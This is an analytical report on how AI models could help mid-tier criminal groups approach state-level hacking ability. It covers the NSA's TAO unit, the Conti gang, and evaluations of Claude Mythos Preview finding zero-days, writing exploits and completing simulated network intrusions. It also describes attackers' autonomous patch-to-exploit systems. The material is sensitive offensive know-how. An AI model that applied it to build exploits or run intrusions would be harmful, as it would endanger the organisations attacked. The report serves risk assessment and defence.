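# State-level hacking skills in criminal hands: what AI tools could mean for mid-tier groups and the tempo of attacks

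## What a state hacking unit does, and what that takes

A few intelligence agencies run units whose job is to break into other people's computer networks. The best known is Tailored Access Operations (TAO), part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. Given enough time, such a unit can get into almost any network it chooses, stay there unnoticed and take what it came for. Criminals also break into networks, mostly to extort money, but they tend to attack whichever networks they find open and rarely pick one in advance.

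AI could narrow this difference because language models can now write software, look for mistakes in it and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Much of what a state unit's staff do is work of this kind. But the unit's strength also comes from its government's power to tap cables, open parcels and protect its hackers from arrest at home. How far AI could lift a mid-tier criminal group towards a state's level depends on how much of the state's ability comes from staff work and how much from government power.

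### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. When a program's maker learns of a flaw, it normally writes a patch, a correction for its customers to install. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A known flaw is one that somebody has published, usually with a patch, and it can still be exploited on any machine without the patch.

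Unpatched machines are plentiful. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, gives the example of Microsoft's mail server. Microsoft issued patches in mid-February 2023. From June, roughly a tenth of the servers counted still lacked them, about 700 machines, most of them in businesses. Attackers study new patches to learn what they repair, and in most cases an exploit was widely available on criminal forums within a week. The two agencies therefore think criminals do not need to develop their own zero-day exploits, which is expensive. A few criminals have still used zero-days, most visibly the Cl0p gang.

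After gaining a foothold, or first access inside a network, an intruder still has to find the machines that matter and get control of them. In a ransomware attack, the intruder then encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. Most large gangs also steal copies of the files and threaten to publish them, and some have dropped encryption and rely on the threat alone.

The people who write ransomware often leave the break-ins to affiliates, criminals who use a ransomware group's software and share the proceeds. Affiliates can gain access themselves or buy it from an initial access broker, a criminal who gathers access to many organisations and sells it. Because a different supplier can sell each step of the attack, the NCSC and NCA believe it is often impossible to attribute an incident to a single culprit.

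An agentic framework is software that lets a language model plan and run a series of steps with tools, with little human direction. For example, the model can start a program and use the result to select the next step. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts, but it loses most of that control once the parameters are on someone else's computer.

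### Tailored Access Operations

Nearly everything public about TAO comes from leaked documents, former officials who spoke anonymously and one speech. Accounts differ on when it began. Aid (2013), in *Inside the NSA’s ultra-secret China hacking group*, dates its creation to 1997. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA in 2000, has written that the unit got its name and structure only in the last days of that year. Matishak (2026), in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*, traces its roots to the early 1990s. The three dates are compatible if a looser group of hackers worked at the agency for some years before it got a formal structure and a name, which seems likely but is a guess.

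Aid, a historian of the NSA, gave the most detailed description of the unit, based on his sources. In 2013 it employed over 1,000 people. About 600 were military and civilian operators who worked in shifts around the clock at an operations centre in Fort Meade, Maryland. The rest supported them. One branch wrote the software, another developed ways to enter networks undetected, and a third built the monitoring hardware and support systems. A fourth included staff on loan from the CIA and the FBI, who arranged for agents abroad to plant devices on equipment so that operators at Fort Meade could reach it remotely. According to a former official, the operators were tapping thousands of foreign computer systems by 2007.

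The unit kept growing. Matishak (2026), in *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*, reports that it had more than 2,000 people before the agency renamed it Computer Network Operations about a decade ago; its current size is secret. The new name came with NSA21, a reorganisation that began in 2016, around the time a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers was leaking NSA tools. NSA21 separated the developers who write the tools from the operators who use them. Former employees still resent this, and some blame it for slower operations.

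In early July 2026 the NSA brought back the old name and began to put developers and operators under one roof again, in a new building. It also invited former members to a reunion at the end of August, hoping some would return. TAO has long had higher turnover than the rest of the agency, and in 2025 the NSA as a whole lost about 2,100 people, 8 percent of its workforce. A former official put TAO's share in the "low dozens", but replacing even that many takes time. Current and former hackers say baseline certification as an operator can take more than a year. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that the agency was replacing its directorates with five centres and expected to place TAO under the one for global intelligence.

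### Joyce's six phases

The one speech is by Rob Joyce, who became head of TAO in April 2013. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference on 27 January 2016, Joyce (2016) told defenders how to frustrate a unit like his. To do so, he explained how such a unit works, dividing an intrusion into six phases.

1. Reconnaissance. The unit studies the network, electronically and sometimes in person, until it knows who the key people are, which accounts matter and how far the network extends.
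2. Initial exploitation. The unit gains its foothold.
3. Establishing persistence. It makes sure that it will keep its access, for instance after a machine restarts.
4. Installing tools. It brings in the programs it needs for the rest of the job.
5. Moving laterally. It goes from the first machine to others, until it reaches those that hold what it wants.
6. Collecting, exfiltrating and exploiting the data. It gathers the material, carries it out of the network and puts it to use.

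The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (Schneier on Security, 2016) that the talk was full of good information but contained "nothing really surprising". A ransomware affiliate goes through much the same phases, but ends with extortion instead of intelligence collection. A team's ability depends on how well, how quietly and against how many defences it can get through these phases, so knowing them is not enough to match TAO.

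Joyce said that state hackers do not commonly depend on zero-days, though many people suppose they do. On any large corporate network, he said, "persistence and focus will get you in" without one, because other ways are easier, less risky and often more productive. The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* reports his explanation that organisations leave known flaws unpatched, leave administrators' passwords where an intruder can read them and miss the warnings in their own logs. When NSA teams tested a network, reported its weaknesses and came back two years later, they found the same weaknesses. Joyce's people often understood a network better than its designers did because they had looked at it for longer.

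Joyce had some reason to play down zero-days. Governments' hoarding of unpublished flaws was politically contentious, and he told the same audience that the NSA held very few and that an outside committee reviewed each new one. But an independent estimate also suggests the number was small. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) cites a 2016 study by Jason Healey of Columbia University, who concluded with high confidence that the US government was keeping probably dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands. A few dozen is still a useful stock for a unit that may need only one to enter a difficult target. Joyce was also talking about big corporate networks. An organisation that patches within days and reads its logs would presumably force him to use zero-days, or methods available only to a state.

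If patient attention is enough to get into most large networks, then the scarce resource has been the time of people who know what to look for, and AI could change that. TAO had 600 operators working rotating shifts to supply that time. A criminal group with a handful of competent people cannot spend months on one company that may never pay.

### Smeets's five elements

More than 40 states have publicly set up some form of military cyber command. According to American University's *Book Review* of *No Shortcuts*, a 2022 book by ETH Zurich researcher Max Smeets, only seven have carried out operations meant to disrupt or damage something: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, North Korea, Iran and Israel. Smeets argues that so few have done so because an effective force needs five things, "people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure, and organizational structure", and all of them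 take more time and money than governments expect.

People come first in both his list and his ranking. A force needs analysts to find flaws, developers to write code, testers, system administrators and operators. It also needs staff to register accounts and buy equipment, strategists, targeting specialists, linguists, analysts who know the target country or organisation, and many lawyers. Sometimes it needs a person on site. Before the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected intelligence that helped to update and install the malware. A ransomware group has no laws of war to comply with and no foreign policy to serve, so it can do without the strategists, targeting specialists and lawyers. Most of the people it does need are technical.

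Smeets agrees with Joyce about exploits. He says known flaws are often as useful as zero-days, because makers are slow to write patches and customers are slow to install them. By his figures, medium-severity flaws in live web applications take an average of just over a month to repair, and makers take an average of 150 days to patch industrial control systems. A single flaw is often not enough, so the attacker has to chain several together.

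The toolset is the collection of programs that operators use once they have a way in. Testing such a program beforehand, against conditions the attacker can only partly foresee, is harder than building it. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks knowing what a tool will encounter, and how to cope with it, is harder than discovering a flaw in the first place.

Infrastructure in Smeets's sense includes the servers and internet addresses from which an operation runs, which the attacker usually abandons if the operation fails. Fancy Bear, a Russian state group, spent more than $95,000 on these to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Infrastructure also includes things an agency keeps for years, such as databases of possible targets and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice and testing. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, kept a database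 of the computers used by engineers and administrators in network operation centres around the world, because people in those jobs have access to many other systems. GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011, going deeper each time.

Organisational structure connects all of these parts, and a bad structure can waste good people. Over the course of a decade, the NSA separated its developers from its operators and then reunited them, which is a fair example if the former employees are right about the effects.

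Smeets writes about military forces that want to cause an effect in the world, often on a particular machine on a particular day. Anyone who only wants to copy or lock files doesn't need everything on his list.

### Skill and privilege

Each of the five elements combines work that a skilled person does at a keyboard with an advantage that comes only from being a government. Software might eventually do the keyboard work, but it cannot supply the government's advantage, however capable it becomes.

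| Element | Skill and labour, which software might supply | State privilege, which software cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| People | Finding flaws, writing code, operating inside a network, translating and reading what comes out | Agents who can approach a target in person; legal protection |
| Exploits | Writing exploits for known flaws, searching for new flaws | Reported advance notice of flaws from a software maker |
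| Toolset | Writing, adapting and testing programs | Interception of hardware on its way to the buyer |
| Infrastructure | Setting up servers, mapping possible targets | Access to internet backbones |
| Organisation | Planning, record-keeping, handing work from one stage to the next | Funding that allows years of patience without any income |

TAO's record has an example of each privilege. Its QUANTUM programme, revealed in leaked documents, could answer a target's request for a web page before the real site did, which is difficult without control over some of the internet's backbone, the main lines that carry traffic between networks. According to a 2013 report in the German magazine Der Spiegel, relayed by Computerworld, TAO could also divert a target's new computer to a secret workshop and install spyware or extra components before sending it on. The press reported the same year that Microsoft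 warned the NSA of flaws before publishing the fixes, and an unnamed Microsoft official confirmed the practice. TAO is also patient. Its spy software may go on collecting for months or years, and Joyce described the approach to a stubborn target as "we'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in".

The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale of attackers that draws the line in about the same place. The scale measures the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out what protection AI companies need for their research secrets.

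| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
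| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

From the first level to the third, attackers gain people, time, money and better equipment. The fourth level adds a different kind of advantage, "state resources such as legal cover, interception of communication infrastructure, and more". An AI system that does the work of many experts could in principle make up for much of what a gang lacks in people and time, but it would bring the gang no closer to having those state resources. It is less clear whether AI could supply the expertise at the fifth level. Software could in principle acquire it, since it is a skill, but a model that has learned from public material does not start with the findings of secret research.

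Skill and privilege are harder to separate than they look in a table. Patience is partly a matter of cost, and a gang that uses an AI agent to watch a network for six months doesn't have to pay a person to do it. But the gang still needs income in the meantime, and every extra month gives the victim another chance to notice the intrusion. If that happens, a state operator loses access, while a criminal may also be arrested.

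Legal protection also varies in degree. Russian-language groups are responsible for most of the high-profile cyber crime against Britain, and the NCA judges it highly likely that any links they have with the Russian state mostly amount to the state tolerating them. This tolerance keeps a gang's members out of prison as long as they stay in Russia. The state can withdraw it, and it does not protect them from foreign sanctions, such as those Britain and the United States placed on seven men from the Conti-Trickbot group in February 2023.

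Only some targets require these privileges. Intercepting parcels and tapping internet backbones help against a foreign ministry or a system that is kept offline. If Joyce was right, attackers can get into most large companies without them, and large companies are where the ransom money is. A criminal group could therefore come close to TAO's results against the victims it cares about while remaining far less capable than TAO against a hardened government network.

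### The mid-tier criminal group

"Mid-tier" has no official definition. The term is most useful for a criminal group that has working technical skill and a steady income, but lacks a state's staff, research or legal protection. Its members can take an intrusion from foothold to ransom demand with tools they have bought, borrowed or adapted. They use known flaws and stolen passwords, and do not regularly discover zero-days. The group has anywhere from a few members to a few dozen. Its income comes from extortion or selling access, and is regular enough to pay members and suppliers but too small to fund long research. On RAND's scale, such a group falls between level 2, a single capable professional, and level 3, ten experienced ones.

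Groups like this seldom choose a victim before looking for a way in. The NCSC and NCA found that criminals gain most of their initial access opportunistically. They scan the internet for a weakness in products that businesses use, or buy access that looks profitable, and only later work out which of the compromised organisations might pay. Few victims do, so effort spent on one particular company brings a poor return. Most of the incidents result from unpatched devices, weak passwords or logins without two-factor authentication, and involve no sophisticated technique. TAO, by contrast, is given a specific target and has to get into it. The ability to do that reliably is probably a better measure of the gap between the two than any difference in tools.

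The best record of how a criminal group staffs itself comes from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of its internal chats. The journalist Brian Krebs went through them day by day on his site, Krebs on Security (2022), and called Conti "perhaps unparalleled" among ransomware groups as an operation against large victims. Conti was well above mid-tier, so the chats are best read as an upper limit on the people and money a mid-tier group has.

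Even at the top end, staff numbers are small compared with Fort Meade's. A manager nicknamed Mango counted 62 people on 18 July 2021, most of them low-level coders and testers, and 87 on salary by 30 July. They worked in departments with their own budgets: coders, testers, administrators, reverse engineers who took software apart to look for weaknesses, and the hackers who broke in. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, also found a human resources department, a hiring process, physical offices and bonus payments. Staff worked a five-day week with staggered shifts, so somebody was always on duty, and most earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month.

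Conti did damage on a national scale with this workforce. On 14 May 2021 it attacked Ireland's health service, whose national and local networks shut down almost completely. The service took until 21 September to restore all its systems, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million. Nothing in the chats that Krebs describes suggests that Conti needed a state's privileges to do this.

Much of the work was tedious. Testers checked about every four hours whether the antivirus program built into Windows had learned to recognise the gang's software, and started again if it had. One of them told a new colleague that the job was "generally not difficult, but monotonous, doing the same thing every day". Administrators also let bills lapse, and several times a week somebody pleaded for money to renew servers and internet addresses, often for sums around $1,000. Conti repeatedly lost control of infected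 machines that it could have held to ransom because of these oversights. Krebs thought the gang was highly effective but remarkably inefficient.

Conti could not keep its people either. Low-level staff burned out and left, rival gangs approached senior staff, and Conti dismissed many employees as a precaution after breaches of its own security. In May 2021 its boss, known as Stern, wanted to hire 100 more people, most of them for the hacking teams. Two months later, readers of the gang's job advertisements were complaining that it was recruiting galley slaves, and it had 62 people on its payroll in total.

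Conti clearly had enough money to pay for more skilled work than it managed to find, even after affiliates and leaders took shares that the payroll does not show. The tracing firm Chainalysis estimated the gang's 2021 revenue at no less than $180 million (Krebs on Security, 2022). At the usual wage, 87 people would have cost between $1 million and $2 million a year. If all of them had earned $10,000 a month, the top of the range that Mango gave for good coders, the annual bill would still have been only about $10 million.

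## Finding software flaws and writing exploits with AI

A group smaller than Conti has little chance of recruiting someone who can find a new flaw and write a reliable exploit for it. In 2026, AI models became able to do much of this work, sometimes for a few thousand dollars.

### From code to a usable exploit

The work starts with a suspicion that some part of a program contains a flaw. Finding flaws in widely used software is hard because other people have already found most of the easy ones. Automatic tools called fuzzers help by feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and recording which ones crash it. They tend to miss mistakes that cause no crash, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Finding those requires reading the code and understanding what the programmer meant it to do.

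Next, the researcher has to confirm the flaw. Many apparent mistakes are harmless because another part of the program stops anyone from reaching them, so the researcher runs the program and tries to trigger the fault on demand. A successful demonstration is called a proof of concept. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that the flaw is real, and an attacker may still be unable to do harm with it.

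The last stage is to make an exploit that works reliably. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of defence, and a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory, so an attacker may have to combine two to four flaws to take control. The exploit must also work on machines that differ from the author's, often at the first attempt. Few people know how to do this, and even they need days or weeks for each flaw.

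### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it generally. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could start fixing their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's researchers found in about a month of testing.

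The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, asked the model to look for a security flaw and left it to work alone. They searched mainly for zero-days, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. Most of the flaws they describe are memory-handling errors, which a separate tool can check automatically.

The model reported thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, and it found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and coming within one level of it in 98 percent. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could describe very few of them in public. This made the total hard for outsiders to check at the time, though the reviewed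 sample makes it credible. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that it already had them in April.

One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic found it in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a server. It did this in several hours without human help. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

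On RAND's scale, $20,000 is twice a single professional's budget for an operation, but only 2% of the $1 million available to a crime syndicate. A mid-tier group could occasionally afford such a search if it had access to a model this good.

In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack. Its only working kernel exploits give more control to someone who already has access to the machine. A criminal could use them after breaking in, but would need another way to get in first.

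The 72.4 percent success rate quoted for Mythos Preview concerns a narrower task. Anthropic asked it to write exploits for a set of flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. These flaws were all patched in the next version of Firefox. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The percentage implies 250 attempts in total, although Carlini and colleagues do not state the number. The test also left out other defences and Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over a page, so the figure is not the chance of taking over a Firefox user's computer.

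Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. It had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), but it could rarely exploit such flaws. Two benchmarks from university researchers and their partners, published within weeks of the announcement, show a similar difference.

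| Test | Conditions | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test | Patched flaws, no sandbox | 181 working exploits | 2 |
| ExploitBench | 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, sandbox on | 21 flaws exploited to full control of the engine | 0 |
| ExploitGym | 898 patched flaws in many programs, two-hour limit, extra defences off | 157 flaws exploited | 15 |

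ExploitBench is the strongest evidence of the three, because it left the sandbox on and its authors, at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, checked the results that Anthropic submitted. In one case the model wrote an exploit that nearly always worked, for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the two authors, had once discussed the same approach with the writer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. In ExploitGym, however, the model failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws within two hours, even with the extra defences off.

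Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation based on 12 real thefts from 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract, and it took $35 million. Exploiting smart contracts is an unusually direct route to money for criminals, who don't have to break into a network or find a victim willing to pay.

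Anthropic did not train the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which suggests that other developers' models will gain the same skill as they improve. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within six to twelve months (between late November 2026 and May 2027).

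### Turning a patch into an exploit

Someone has to discover a zero-day, but the patch for a known flaw shows where to look. Anyone who compares the program's old and new versions can see what changed and work out the mistake from that.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, about a month's pay for an ordinary Conti employee. In a few cases the model referred to explanations others had already published, so memory may have helped it. The researchers doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally complex exploits for new flaws.

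By autumn 2026 people outside the AI companies were getting exploits from language models quickly enough to matter in real attacks. In late August attackers were exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut, a print management program. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, another set of attackers began a campaign, and they are believed to have built their exploits the same way. They broke into 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026).

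The PaperCut attackers had chosen one pair of flaws that was already in the news. In November, Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, described a system that also automated the choice of flaws. It monitored patches for popular web software, drafted exploits from them and ran the exploits without human involvement. Google found the system on a server its operator had left exposed, next to data taken from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind. The system used several models, including some on the operator's own hardware, which AI companies cannot cut off by closing an account.

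Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on known flaws than to search for zero-days, because a patch narrows the code they have to study. This seems especially true for criminals, since a search for zero-days can cost $20,000 and find nothing useful, while a patch guarantees that there was a flaw. State groups also use models this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. Google concluded that managing such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI.

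### The volume of fixes

The supply of patches to study is growing quickly. Google counted 5,045 newly published flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in a speech on 3 November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

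A software fix protects the customers who install it, but attackers can study it to learn how to attack those who haven't. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more were doing so within a week. The discovery was meant to help defenders, but criminals and others used the flaw against customers who had not yet installed the patch.

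Most fixes are no use to a criminal, though. By the end of August, attackers had exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws published in 2026, according to Google. Some flaws are minor, some are in products few people use, and others can be exploited only under rare conditions. Even at $2,000 each, exploits for a thousand kernel flaws would cost $2 million, so a mid-tier group would still have to choose among them. Judging which flaws are worth the effort is also specialist work, but Mythos Preview did a version of it when it cut the list of 100 Linux flaws to 40.

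### A criminal zero-day

In May 2026 Google reported the first case of criminals having a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, let an intruder skip the second step of a two-step login. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

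Google said it had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. Its public evidence is the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, had the tidy layout of a textbook example and included a made-up severity score. Criminals do not usually put such explanations in their tools, so this is strong evidence that a model wrote at least part of the code.

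The code is much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have noticed the mistake and then asked a model to write the program, and the code would look the same. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error of a kind that language models are good at spotting and older tools usually miss. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but people find logic errors too. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the criminals' conversations with the model.

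The exploit also seems to have done little harm. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented its use", while The Next Web reported in *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* that Google had stopped the attack before it started. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals made errors in deploying the exploit, which probably hindered them. The exploit also required a valid username and password.

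### Whether zero-days were the obstacle

A common objection to worrying about AI and exploits is that attackers can already get in without new exploits, so giving them more should not change much. The need for a password in that case supports this objection. Criminals mostly get in through stolen or weak passwords and flaws that have had patches for months, and Joyce said that even TAO seldom needed zero-days. The NCSC said in November that state-linked hackers, too, often exploit flaws that the victim could have patched.

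Figures from the first half of 2026 are consistent with this. VulnCheck, a company that records which flaws attackers use, identified 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI. It could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for all flaws. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, quoted in The Next Web, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The number of published flaws rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number exploited rose by only 10 percent.

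However, VulnCheck's figures are weak evidence of what criminals do with AI, because the people who credit a flaw to AI are mostly researchers reporting it to the maker, and a criminal who finds one has every reason to keep it secret. Google adds that public records have no standard label for discovery by AI, and that cloud companies often repair such flaws without publishing them. The count also omits cases in which a person found the flaw and AI wrote the exploit, and those cases probably matter more for criminals.

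Google's own figures, which run two months longer, show a larger rise. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. TechInformed reports that Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and that the annual total had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. At 11 a month, the 2026 total would be about 130. Subtracting zero-days from the totals leaves roughly three exploited known flaws a month in 2025 and between six and seven in 2026, so known flaws account for slightly more than half of the monthly increase. This is the pattern one would expect if attackers were using AI mainly to study patches, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

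Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives another reason to doubt a surge in zero-days. Of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 23 percent were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 29 percent in 2025. That period ended before the PaperCut attacks and the automated system that Google found, so a change in the autumn remains possible. But Horne's agency said in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws.

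Criminals did not need AI-found zero-days to make a living, as the objection says, but it assumes that they will keep attacking the same victims. When an exploit takes a specialist several weeks, a gang with one specialist will choose a product with thousands of customers. Suppose another product has only 50 customers, two of which would pay $20,000 each. An exploit for it would not be worth weeks of the specialist's time, but it would be well worth $2,000 and a day of computing. Cheap exploits could therefore expose organisations whose main protection was using unusual software.

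Speed has a similar effect. An exploit that is ready months after a patch works only against customers who still haven't installed the patch, while one that is ready within a day can work against nearly all of them. That includes companies that install patches within a week, which has so far kept them fairly safe from criminals.

The PaperCut campaign shows what this might look like. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 440 servers belonged to educational organisations. That may be because schools and universities do a lot of printing. Criminals also attacked schools long before they had AI, so the campaign does not prove that easier exploit writing has changed whom they attack. It does show that attackers could reach hundreds of organisations four days after a disclosure, before many of them would normally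 have installed a patch.

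## Running an intrusion through a network with AI agents

The PaperCut attackers reached 440 print servers within days, but the files, backups and administrators' accounts that make a victim pay are usually on other machines. The intruder has to find a way to them through an unfamiliar network, which used to take more hours of skilled human work than any other part of a break-in. During 2026, AI agents became able to do this without human help in simulated networks, in one case for about $50. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company.

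### From the foothold to the objective

An intruder who breaks into a network usually controls one machine at first, often with the limited rights of an ordinary employee, and knows little about the rest of the network. The intruder first maps the network to learn which machines exist, what they do and which accounts can reach them, then tries to gain privileges, meaning rights beyond those of the first account. With better rights, the intruder can move to another machine, look around from there and repeat the process until the objective is in reach. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, gives the typical objective as control of the domain, the central system that decides who may log in to what. A domain administrator can get into most of the machines in the domain.

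These goals are the same in nearly every break-in, but the steps to reach them differ. Companies build their networks over many years and accumulate old servers, forgotten accounts and exceptions to the usual rules. Nobody can write a program in advance that handles all of this. Somebody has to read the result of each attempt, guess what it means and choose the next one, which takes experience. In 2021, Conti's boss wanted to hire 100 more people, most of them for the hacking teams.

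Intrusions also involve a lot of failure. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and each step works 95 percent of the time. If a single failure ended the attempt, only 0.95³², or about 19 percent, of intrusions would succeed. An intruder who notices each failure and gets one more equally good try succeeds at 99.75 percent of the steps and completes about 92 percent of the intrusions. Real steps are not independent and some are much harder than others, but the example shows why a model that is good at every separate skill can still fail to complete an intrusion if it doesn't recover from mistakes.

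### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network to test whether models could carry out an entire intrusion. This cyber range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections, The Decoder reports, and the agent starts without any passwords. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, along a vulnerable route that AISI built in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

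In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed there, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not among the industrial equipment.

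AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker could probably do somewhat better by paying for longer runs.

The software around the model matters too. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes intrusion tests run by Booz Allen. Given one stolen employee login, Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. It was also the only model to break in and take the domain without a login. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18, but that ranking no longer held once Booz Allen gave it inexpensive attack software. Booz Allen concludes that testing models by themselves understates the risk. The firm has an interest in alarming results, since it does a lot of work for the US government and uses the tests to call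 for more spending on AI attack and defence. Still, the finding fits AISI's view that its own simple agentic framework holds models back.

Both of AISI's early ranges were easy targets because they had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off a security alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

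### Time horizons

AISI uses time horizons to measure how quickly models are improving. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, uses a rate of 80 percent and self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small allowance, to compare old models with new ones.

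Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at tasks of this kind that take an expert 16 minutes.

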